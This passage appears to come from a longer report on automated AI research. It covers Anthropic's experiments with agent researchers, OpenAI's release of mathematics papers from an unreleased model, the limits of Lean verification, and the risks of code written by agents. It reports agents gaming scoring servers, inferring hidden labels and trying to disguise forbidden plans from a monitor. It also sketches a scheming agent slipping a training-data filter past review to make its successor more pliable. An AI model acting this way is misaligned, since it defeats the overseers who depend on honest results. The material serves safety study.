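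Tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop the methods provide a better test. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

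The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78, so the best method may not have been tried at this scale. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out what the larger model knew, because they only asked it to choose between two replies without reasoning first. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

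### Right answers by the wrong route

A persuasive paper couldn't have raised an agent's PGR, because the server received only predictions. But the agents found other ways to raise it. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best by chance, or inferred some of the hidden labels from changes in their score.

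None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found more. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries in which agents gamed the task.

The proof box described earlier also relied on a machine to check the output, but a sound proof checker accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms, whereas Anthropic's server rewarded correct predictions however the agent had arrived at them. The purpose of the experiment was to learn about supervising an AI whose work people can't check. Running a program is an excellent way to check it, but people learn nothing about that kind of supervision from doing so.

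Held-out data, which researchers keep back while the agents improve their methods, didn't always expose these tricks. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding datasets also did well on separate test problems of a different kind or difficulty. For example, if the most common answer is usually right in one mathematics competition, it may well be right in the next. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

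### Ten known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten known faults in language models. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents weren't allowed to use answers from a stronger model. The last column shows the best method's improvement as a share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

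| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
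| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each percentage combines results from three to five benchmarks. A model that scores 0.6 on a benchmark before training and 0.8 afterwards has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57 percent. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks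 would score zero.

The agents knew which benchmark scores they had to improve but never saw the test questions. For each fault, the researchers also held out one more benchmark, in files the agents had no permission to open. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection tested models using software tools, a different setting from the benchmarks the agents worked on. The one for power seeking was less different, since it consisted of other games from the same collection.

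On all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The improvement persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Because they had used the held-out benchmark to select those methods, they also ran an independent test with Petri, a tool for the automated auditing described earlier, and found an improvement for almost every fault.

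Working on several benchmarks at once was essential. When one team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one benchmark the team hadn't worked on and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on another. A laboratory that saw only the first figure might have adopted the method.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always come with a better rating from Petri. For deception, Petri's average rating of the untrained model was 7.5 on a scale where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. A method near the bottom raised it to 8.1, although it had slightly improved the benchmark score. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two faults,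 so they treat this pattern as an open question.

An AI monitor read each method's code before training, and another check afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight they had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor and the agents both ran on Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots, the kind of correlation that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

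### Thirty ideas from people

The August study also asked 28 human researchers for training methods. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

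Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could run an experiment, see what went wrong and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks for lost ability, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction after a first experiment.

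The results for deception suggest that testing mattered more than originality. Anthropic's public post reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals, but that their best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Both methods used the same basic idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

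Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The study suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That conclusion is too strong if "guidance" includes everything people contributed, because all the agents had a survey of earlier research to read, and people had chosen the faults, the benchmarks and the rules. Chen and colleagues propose a more convincing division of labour, in which people would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine the results.

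### A narrower title

The study has several versions, which make different claims. The blog version and a PDF on Anthropic's website state that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The preprint's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, omits "reliably" and covers only failures that researchers can already describe and measure. All three abstracts limit their conclusions to such failures, so the preprint's title fits the evidence better.

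Smaller changes in wording go in the same direction. The PDF's abstract has "preserving general capability", while the other two have "largely preserving". The preprint's abstract also adds that the human methods were "one-shot".

One change between the blog version and the preprint concerns the warning from Bowkis and colleagues about errors that get past human judges. The blog version says this work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The preprint attributes this to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". The preprint's wording is more accurate, because fallible people selected the benchmarks after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers from each, and language models grade many of the answers.

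Anthropic's public post makes a stronger claim than any of these versions. It says the agents found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities", which the study's measurements don't support.

### Damage that passed the check

The researchers rejected a method because of lost ability only if its score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions fell by clearly more than chance could explain. With 200 or 300 questions in each test, the score had to fall by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

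Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed Chen and colleagues' check for lost ability. If training had no real effect and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, since they come from only five original models, but they point to a real decline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

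In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method reached 48, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this side effect and measured refusals, so they rejected the method. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 failed the refusal test. Without that test, a less helpful model would have come first. Researchers can set up such tests in advance only for side effects they have thought of.

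### Faults without a score

Agents can't work this way on a fault that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new to have one, or seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one, but could become dangerous in more capable models. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing a fix would take much longer than half an hour and the agents could try far fewer ideas. The researchers worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

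They also had Claude Sonnet 5 train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, though that procedure presumably has to deal with much more than these ten faults.

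The result is striking, but Petri supplied the score Sonnet was trying to raise, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. Anyone using it in an overall safety assessment would still have to judge how much they can infer from the ten scores about what else the model might do.

### Knowing that it works and knowing why

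Each agent in the August study had to write a short paper explaining its method before training began, and couldn't revise it after seeing the result. This prevented the agent from inventing a reason to fit the result. The winning method for deception used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in them was true. The agent argued in its paper that the model would therefore have to learn to respond to the truth of a statement, instead of contradicting everything a user added. The score of 82 percent is good evidence that the method worked on the benchmarks, but not that this explanation is right. To test the explanation, somebody would have to repeat the training without the pairs.

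In April, the researchers could still follow the agents' ideas, and understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. One method, which the researchers called "alien", was unusual but not difficult to understand. It kept the training examples whose labels best matched the way the student already grouped similar texts.

Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because some successful methods will then be hard to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their work legible. But if people judged legibility, the agents would again have a reason to write explanations that satisfy readers, true or not.

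## OpenAI's mathematics of 2026: an unreleased model known by its papers

An AI's work should be easiest to accept in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without trusting its author. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts from a model it had not released or named. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", then OpenAI's flagship.

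Outside mathematicians had the model's papers, some proofs that a computer could check, and a few summaries of its reasoning, but they couldn't ask it questions. This is the closest a real system has come to the oracle arrangement, although OpenAI's staff could use the model freely and decided which of its answers other people would see.

### From a literature search to checked proofs

The company had misjudged its models' mathematics before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the correction by Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems. "Open" on his site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed, which was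 useful but wasn't a discovery.

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five of the ten attempts were very likely correct. OpenAI staff had suggested strategies to the model, asked it to clarify steps after expert feedback, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. Despite this involvement, they believed a wrong proof of problem 2 until the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis changed their minds.

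On 1 August the company published ten more results, this time with formal proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the formal proofs had no missing steps, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve.

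One of the ten results strengthened a theorem that Henry Yuen proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he would need some time to digest the new proof, but presumed it was correct because it reportedly came with a Lean formalisation. Before Lean, a specialist would normally have had to understand such a proof before accepting it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof is meant to show that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17.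 Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute would only call the problem "apparently" solved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on related equations, accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which the company denied.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI had meanwhile said that the model had solved more than a hundred other open problems, without saying which. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

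The manuscripts form 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper was one agent's response to one prompt, which resembles an oracle answering a question.

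International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some large claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. That manuscript didn't follow the fixed procedure, and people edited it for readability.

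About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain mistakes. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the company describing the manuscripts as raw research data. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

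The figure of 4,000 is important because it addresses the complaint about August. If each family solved one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 percent of the 4,000. The failures matter a great deal for a manuscript that nobody has checked, but not for a theorem with a sound formal proof, since a proof found after 3,999 failures is as good as one found on the first attempt.

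Suppose the model solved 350 problems and failed on 3,650, and one failure in a hundred got past everyone who screened it. About 36 of the 386 accepted results would then be wrong, or roughly one in eleven. If the model had solved the same 350 out of only 1,000 problems, the same screening would have let through six or seven wrong results, or about one in 55 of those accepted. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model couldn't solve. They would help readers judge how hard the solved problems were and how often the model produces a convincing failure.

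It is also unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had. OpenAI didn't respond on this point. In the proof oracle described earlier, people chose the theorems so that the AI couldn't steer their attention. If this model posed some of its own problems, the repository's readers don't have that protection, even if every proof is correct.

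The manuscripts can't show whether the claim about single prompts is true. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat it as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### One mistake in three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

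The company also revised fourteen manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation. Infobae's later article, relying on The Conversation, states that faults had invalidated the conclusions of some of the corrected papers.

Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. If OpenAI found them, it did so within a day of publication, and might have caught them before publication by waiting another day.

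The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. That is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because it counts only those whose errors somebody noticed almost immediately. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Only two papers depended on the faulty one, but such dependence worries mathematicians. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned in June that errors would spread as people built new results on faulty foundations. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* quotes her in its account of the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Mathematicians can build on a new result quickly. In May, OpenAI published an AI's disproof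 of a conjecture about distances between points, and by August it could name five papers by other mathematicians that followed from it. The October error stayed within OpenAI's own collection, so the company could withdraw all three papers at once. If other people had written the two dependent papers, they would first have had to hear about the problem.

Public confirmation has been slow. Infobae's article of 29 November still gives the formalised share as about 42 percent and mentions no withdrawals beyond the first three. The formalised results have by far the best support. Acceptance of many of the others, including results on some of the most famous problems, depends on specialists who may not have started reading them.

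### Sixteen years of reading

If a specialist needed one week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person nearly sixteen years, working 46 weeks a year. Many would probably take longer than a week, since journals often take months or years to review an important result.

Lean reduces the work. If 42 percent of the manuscripts are formalised, the same share as for the main results, and a specialist needs only a day to check that each formal theorem states what the paper claims, the total falls to about ten years. Readers would then know that the formalised theorems are true, but would not have studied why.

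Producing the papers was much faster than reading them would be. At three hours for each of the 372 families, the successful attempts took 1,116 hours of computing in OpenAI's units. Reading everything, at 40 hours a week, would take 28,880 hours, or about 26 times as long. The exact ratio means little, because the company can run many copies of the model at once, while only twenty people may understand a particular area of algebra.

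A hundred specialists could in theory finish in about seven weeks, if each was qualified and willing to read what remained. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been formally verified. Finding the relevant manuscripts also takes time. OpenAI supplied a guide of about forty pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the list of abstracts overwhelming.

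The writing is another obstacle for readers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He read them because they came from OpenAI, whose reputation got the model a hearing that the papers alone wouldn't have earned. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at, and found them better at citing other authors.

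Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems but couldn't follow it, and would have rejected it at once as a journal reviewer. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* adds that Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results and was told that the result was a serious hallucination which nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That answer doesn't show that the result is wrong, because a weaker model may be unable to follow a stronger one's proof, or may reject any surprising claim about a famous problem. A mathematician who asked a chatbot in the hope of saving a week's work would therefore have learned very little.

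### What a Lean check guarantees

As with the proof box, a proof that passes Lean's check establishes the formal theorem, no matter who wrote the proof. Authors can mark a gap in a Lean proof with the word "sorry", so readers have to confirm that no "sorry" remains and that nobody has added an axiom.

Readers must then compare the formal theorem with the claim in the paper, and small conventions can mislead them. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a paper may mean something different there. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whose ideas it uses, so it would not have prevented the mistake about the Erdős problems or the missing citations in August.

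Another limit is easier to overlook. A Lean proof doesn't show that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the written proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, while p(0) is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the successful check as approval of the written argument would have accepted a false factorisation.

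This happens because the usual procedure never compares the final Lean code with the written proof. An AI writes code based on the proof, then revises the code until Lean accepts it. If the proof contains an error, the AI can only succeed by departing from it. This is useful to readers who want to know whether the theorem is true, but bad for those who want to learn from the paper.

### Two proofs of one theorem

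Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One case involves a step where the proof has to find a function from its rate of change, F, in a fixed direction. A lemma limits how large the derivatives of the answer, here called G, can be. If size(G, m) is the largest value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

written proof: size(G, m) ≤ C × size(F, m + 4)

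Lean proof: size(G, m) ≤ K × size(F, m + 5)

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The written lemma needs six derivatives of F to control two derivatives of the answer, while the Lean version needs seven. The written lemma is therefore stronger, and it hasn't been verified in Lean.

Both proofs break F into waves and add up their contributions. The written proof uses terms that shrink roughly as the inverse cube of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses terms that shrink as the inverse fourth power, which is why it needs an extra derivative.

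The extra derivative evidently does no harm to the final theorem, because Lean accepted a complete proof that uses the weaker bound. But a mathematician might use the paper's four-derivative lemma in her work on another equation. She might reasonably think Lean had checked it, since Bastounis and colleagues quote OpenAI's repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. If the lemma were wrong, her result could fail in the same way as October's two dependent papers.

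A second, larger mismatch is in a step that shows two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using only a measure of how much the solutions differ. The Lean version also uses a measure of how quickly that difference varies from place to place. It reaches its bound by a different argument, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does give a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is well supported, but the paper meant to explain it still needs ordinary peer review.

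They also prove that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. The meaning of a mathematical text can depend on the answer to a computation, for instance when a definition makes sense only if some equation has a solution. They conclude that resolving all such ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so people may still be able to compare a particular lemma with its Lean version.

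AI can help with the comparison. Astra found each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes when somebody told it which part of the proof to examine. Confirming them by hand was slow and delicate. A laboratory could run such a search before publication and list every mismatched lemma it finds. Someone would still need to check the list, and an empty list wouldn't prove that the texts agree.

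Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody then has to check the new translation. People do want one, though. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

### Three ways to release a result

Three days before that meeting, OpenAI had announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and released each in a different way.

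| | Mathematics | Computer science | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A conjecture about how waves spread holds in every dimension | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Yang–Mills theory exists |
| AI's written proof | Public at once | Public at once | Held back until late November |
| Who explains it | Anyone who wants to | A group of experts, as well as anyone else | A committee of five physicists |

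The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logical problem. Hundreds of papers assume it, in fields from databases to computational biology. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the group explaining the disproof includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis. They know the subject and have strong reason to look for a mistake, and because the proof is public, others can look too. OpenAI claims no academic credit for the results. The experts get credit for their explanations, and must also credit the people whose ideas the model used. The chance of credit gives busy specialists a reason to read the work, and this arrangement looks like the best of the three.

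The physics result concerns equations that physicists use successfully to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Proving that a theory satisfying these equations exists is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half, known as the mass gap, is to prove that the theory contains no massless particles. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a critic's blog at Columbia University, reproduces OpenAI's chronology, in which the model produced a written proof on 9 September. Because the proof was long and complex, the company waited for the Lean formalisation, which was finished on 16 October.

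OpenAI then announced the result but left the 1,147-page proof with the committee, which wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. One person reading ten pages a day would have needed 115 working days to finish it. The physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November, fifteen days after the announcement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the formalisation, which ran to about a million lines, matched the problem. They published the code but withheld the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

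That was a sensible way to use two weeks, since Lean can check the steps but people have to check the statement. But it gave the committee little reason to withhold the written text, which it hadn't relied on. Its members defended the delay by saying they had thought it "our responsibility to check it carefully before distributing it". As a commenter replied under *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, OpenAI had already publicised the claim. It was too late to stop a misleading claim from spreading, and withholding the proof kept other experts from challenging it.

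They did object once they could see the code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that the theorem isn't the one the prize asks for. The official problem description accepts a weak form of existence only if the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and the post maintains that OpenAI proved only the weak form. Edward Witten, who helped to write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone", which doesn't settle whether it meets the official conditions. Both sides can accept all million lines of the code and still disagree about that.

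OpenAI's announcement went further, claiming a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. For about a month, only the committee had the manuscript. When the committee released it, the blog's author pointed out that its model has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their mass. He considers the claim fraudulent. His reading is hostile, but any physicist with the text can check whether the Higgs field is missing.

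Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it, so the written proof was not the only one. Bastounis and colleagues' warning applies to these too, since a fluent explanation of a million lines of code may describe a different argument from the one Lean checked.

### What the advisers asked for

OpenAI had sought advice on how to publish, and after the Navier–Stokes announcement it approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members include Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits their public statements.

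AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. According to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, AGMAI's concerns include a two-tier system in which laboratories get ahead of everyone else. The group also says AI has broken a norm among mathematicians, who expect anyone who publishes a paper to understand its argument, to have verified it and to take responsibility for it. An AI can produce an argument that the person who prompted it can't follow, so there may be nobody who can answer questions about the paper.

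Since the laboratories were unlikely to stop, the group also recommended how they should publish. It said they should release results promptly in a repository that no AI company controls, formalise proofs where possible, and add notes linking the written text to the Lean code. Such notes would have made the Navier–Stokes mismatches easier to find. The group said the laboratories should disclose the model, the prompts, the computing cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and should pay for work that helps people understand the results.

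OpenAI followed part of this in October. It gave the number of problems and an average cost, formalised many of the proofs, kept a record of corrections and promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it used its own GitHub repository and withheld the model's name and the prompts. Engadget described the advisory group as having confirmed the results. The group denies this, saying that its participation validates nothing and that publication is only a first step towards human understanding.

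Checking papers before release delays them. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would probably have avoided the three withdrawals, because formalisation would have either failed or produced a proof that avoided the sign error. The group's answer is to publish unformalised papers, clearly labelled, when waiting would take too long. For Yang–Mills, OpenAI's wait for Lean was easier to defend than the committee's wait afterwards, and AGMAI called for the details to be released immediately.

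The group also wants mathematicians, not the laboratories, to direct the work of understanding these results. OpenAI's expert groups do not fit this aim well, because the company chose which results to have explained and invited the experts to explain them.

AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, called the October release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had made a more moderate case. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding, which takes time and human contact. Michael Douglas of Harvard, who sits on the Yang–Mills committee, welcomed the October release as the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

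A boycott would also reduce the number of readers. Using AI through its papers requires experts who are willing to read them, and OpenAI has lost some of those experts by the way it released these papers. *Getting Access*, another post on the Columbia blog, reports that some physicists at a workshop in autumn 2026 would discuss their ideas only if no one from the laboratories was present, because they feared that a company would take the ideas and use its better models to develop them first.

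One reason OpenAI gives for continuing is that its models had reached the top of its existing mathematical benchmarks, so it needed harder problems to measure them. That explains why it ran the tests, but not why it published 722 manuscripts on one day. OpenAI also wants the results to speed up mathematics, and argues in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that such models could give researchers new tools for discovery.

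Mathematicians' most basic request is for access to the model. Access would let them repeat the results, ask the model to explain a lemma and find out how often it fails. It would also give the model a much wider output channel than a set of checked proofs, which conflicts with the idea behind an oracle. OpenAI says it is working on releasing the model responsibly but hasn't given a date. It hasn't presented the papers as a safer substitute for access. If a laboratory did withhold a model because it was dangerous, readers would have to judge the model's papers without being able to question it.

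## Code and research agents: output that acts when it is run

Much of what automated researchers produce is code, including the experiments behind their papers and the programs that train new models. A mathematician who doubts a manuscript can simply put it aside, but code takes effect when a computer runs it, even if nobody has understood it.

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request. Automatic tests run the changed program, a colleague may read the change, and somebody merges it into the code that everyone uses. Even a rejected change has usually already run in the tests. A reader has to understand at least a paper's main claim to act on it, but a reviewer can merge a pull request just by clicking a button, and some companies let software approve the change.

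### One line in a training script

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to speed up the script that trains its next chatbot on 100,000 sample conversations. A few very long conversations take up most of the memory, so the agent adds a line that skips any conversation above a certain length. Training now takes a third less time.

The change passes its tests, which check that the script runs, saves the model correctly and reduces the model's errors during training. The tests use fifty short conversations, and the new line skips none of them. The agent accurately reports that the change removes only 3 percent of the data.

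But in 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations, the assistant keeps to a correct answer while a user argues with it. Arguments take time, so 1,600 of these conversations are long, and the new line removes them. With 80 percent of the examples gone, the finished chatbot gives in more easily to a persistent user. The laboratory's test for flattery doesn't detect the change because it also uses short conversations.

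A reviewer could understand the line of code and still approve it. She would have to look at the conversations it removes to find the fault, and she has little reason to do so because programmers often skip long examples to save memory. A scheming agent that wanted a more pliable successor could submit the same line with the same explanation.

Deleting a flawed line of research code takes seconds, but a chatbot already trained with it keeps what it learned until the laboratory retrains it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that flaws which pass from research code into trained models are therefore expensive to repair and may be impossible to detect.

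Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task, which is to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that real training runs wouldn't speed up this much. An agent this good at finding shortcuts may also exploit gaps in the checks, as agents did in Anthropic's alignment experiments.

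### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their code and research AI now produces. The companies compile all of these figures themselves from internal records.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts only lines that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

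The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The number of lines still matters for reviewers, because an engineer who spent an hour a day reading her colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much with the same care.

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. The company tested it on old changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement, but it would still have let most of them through.

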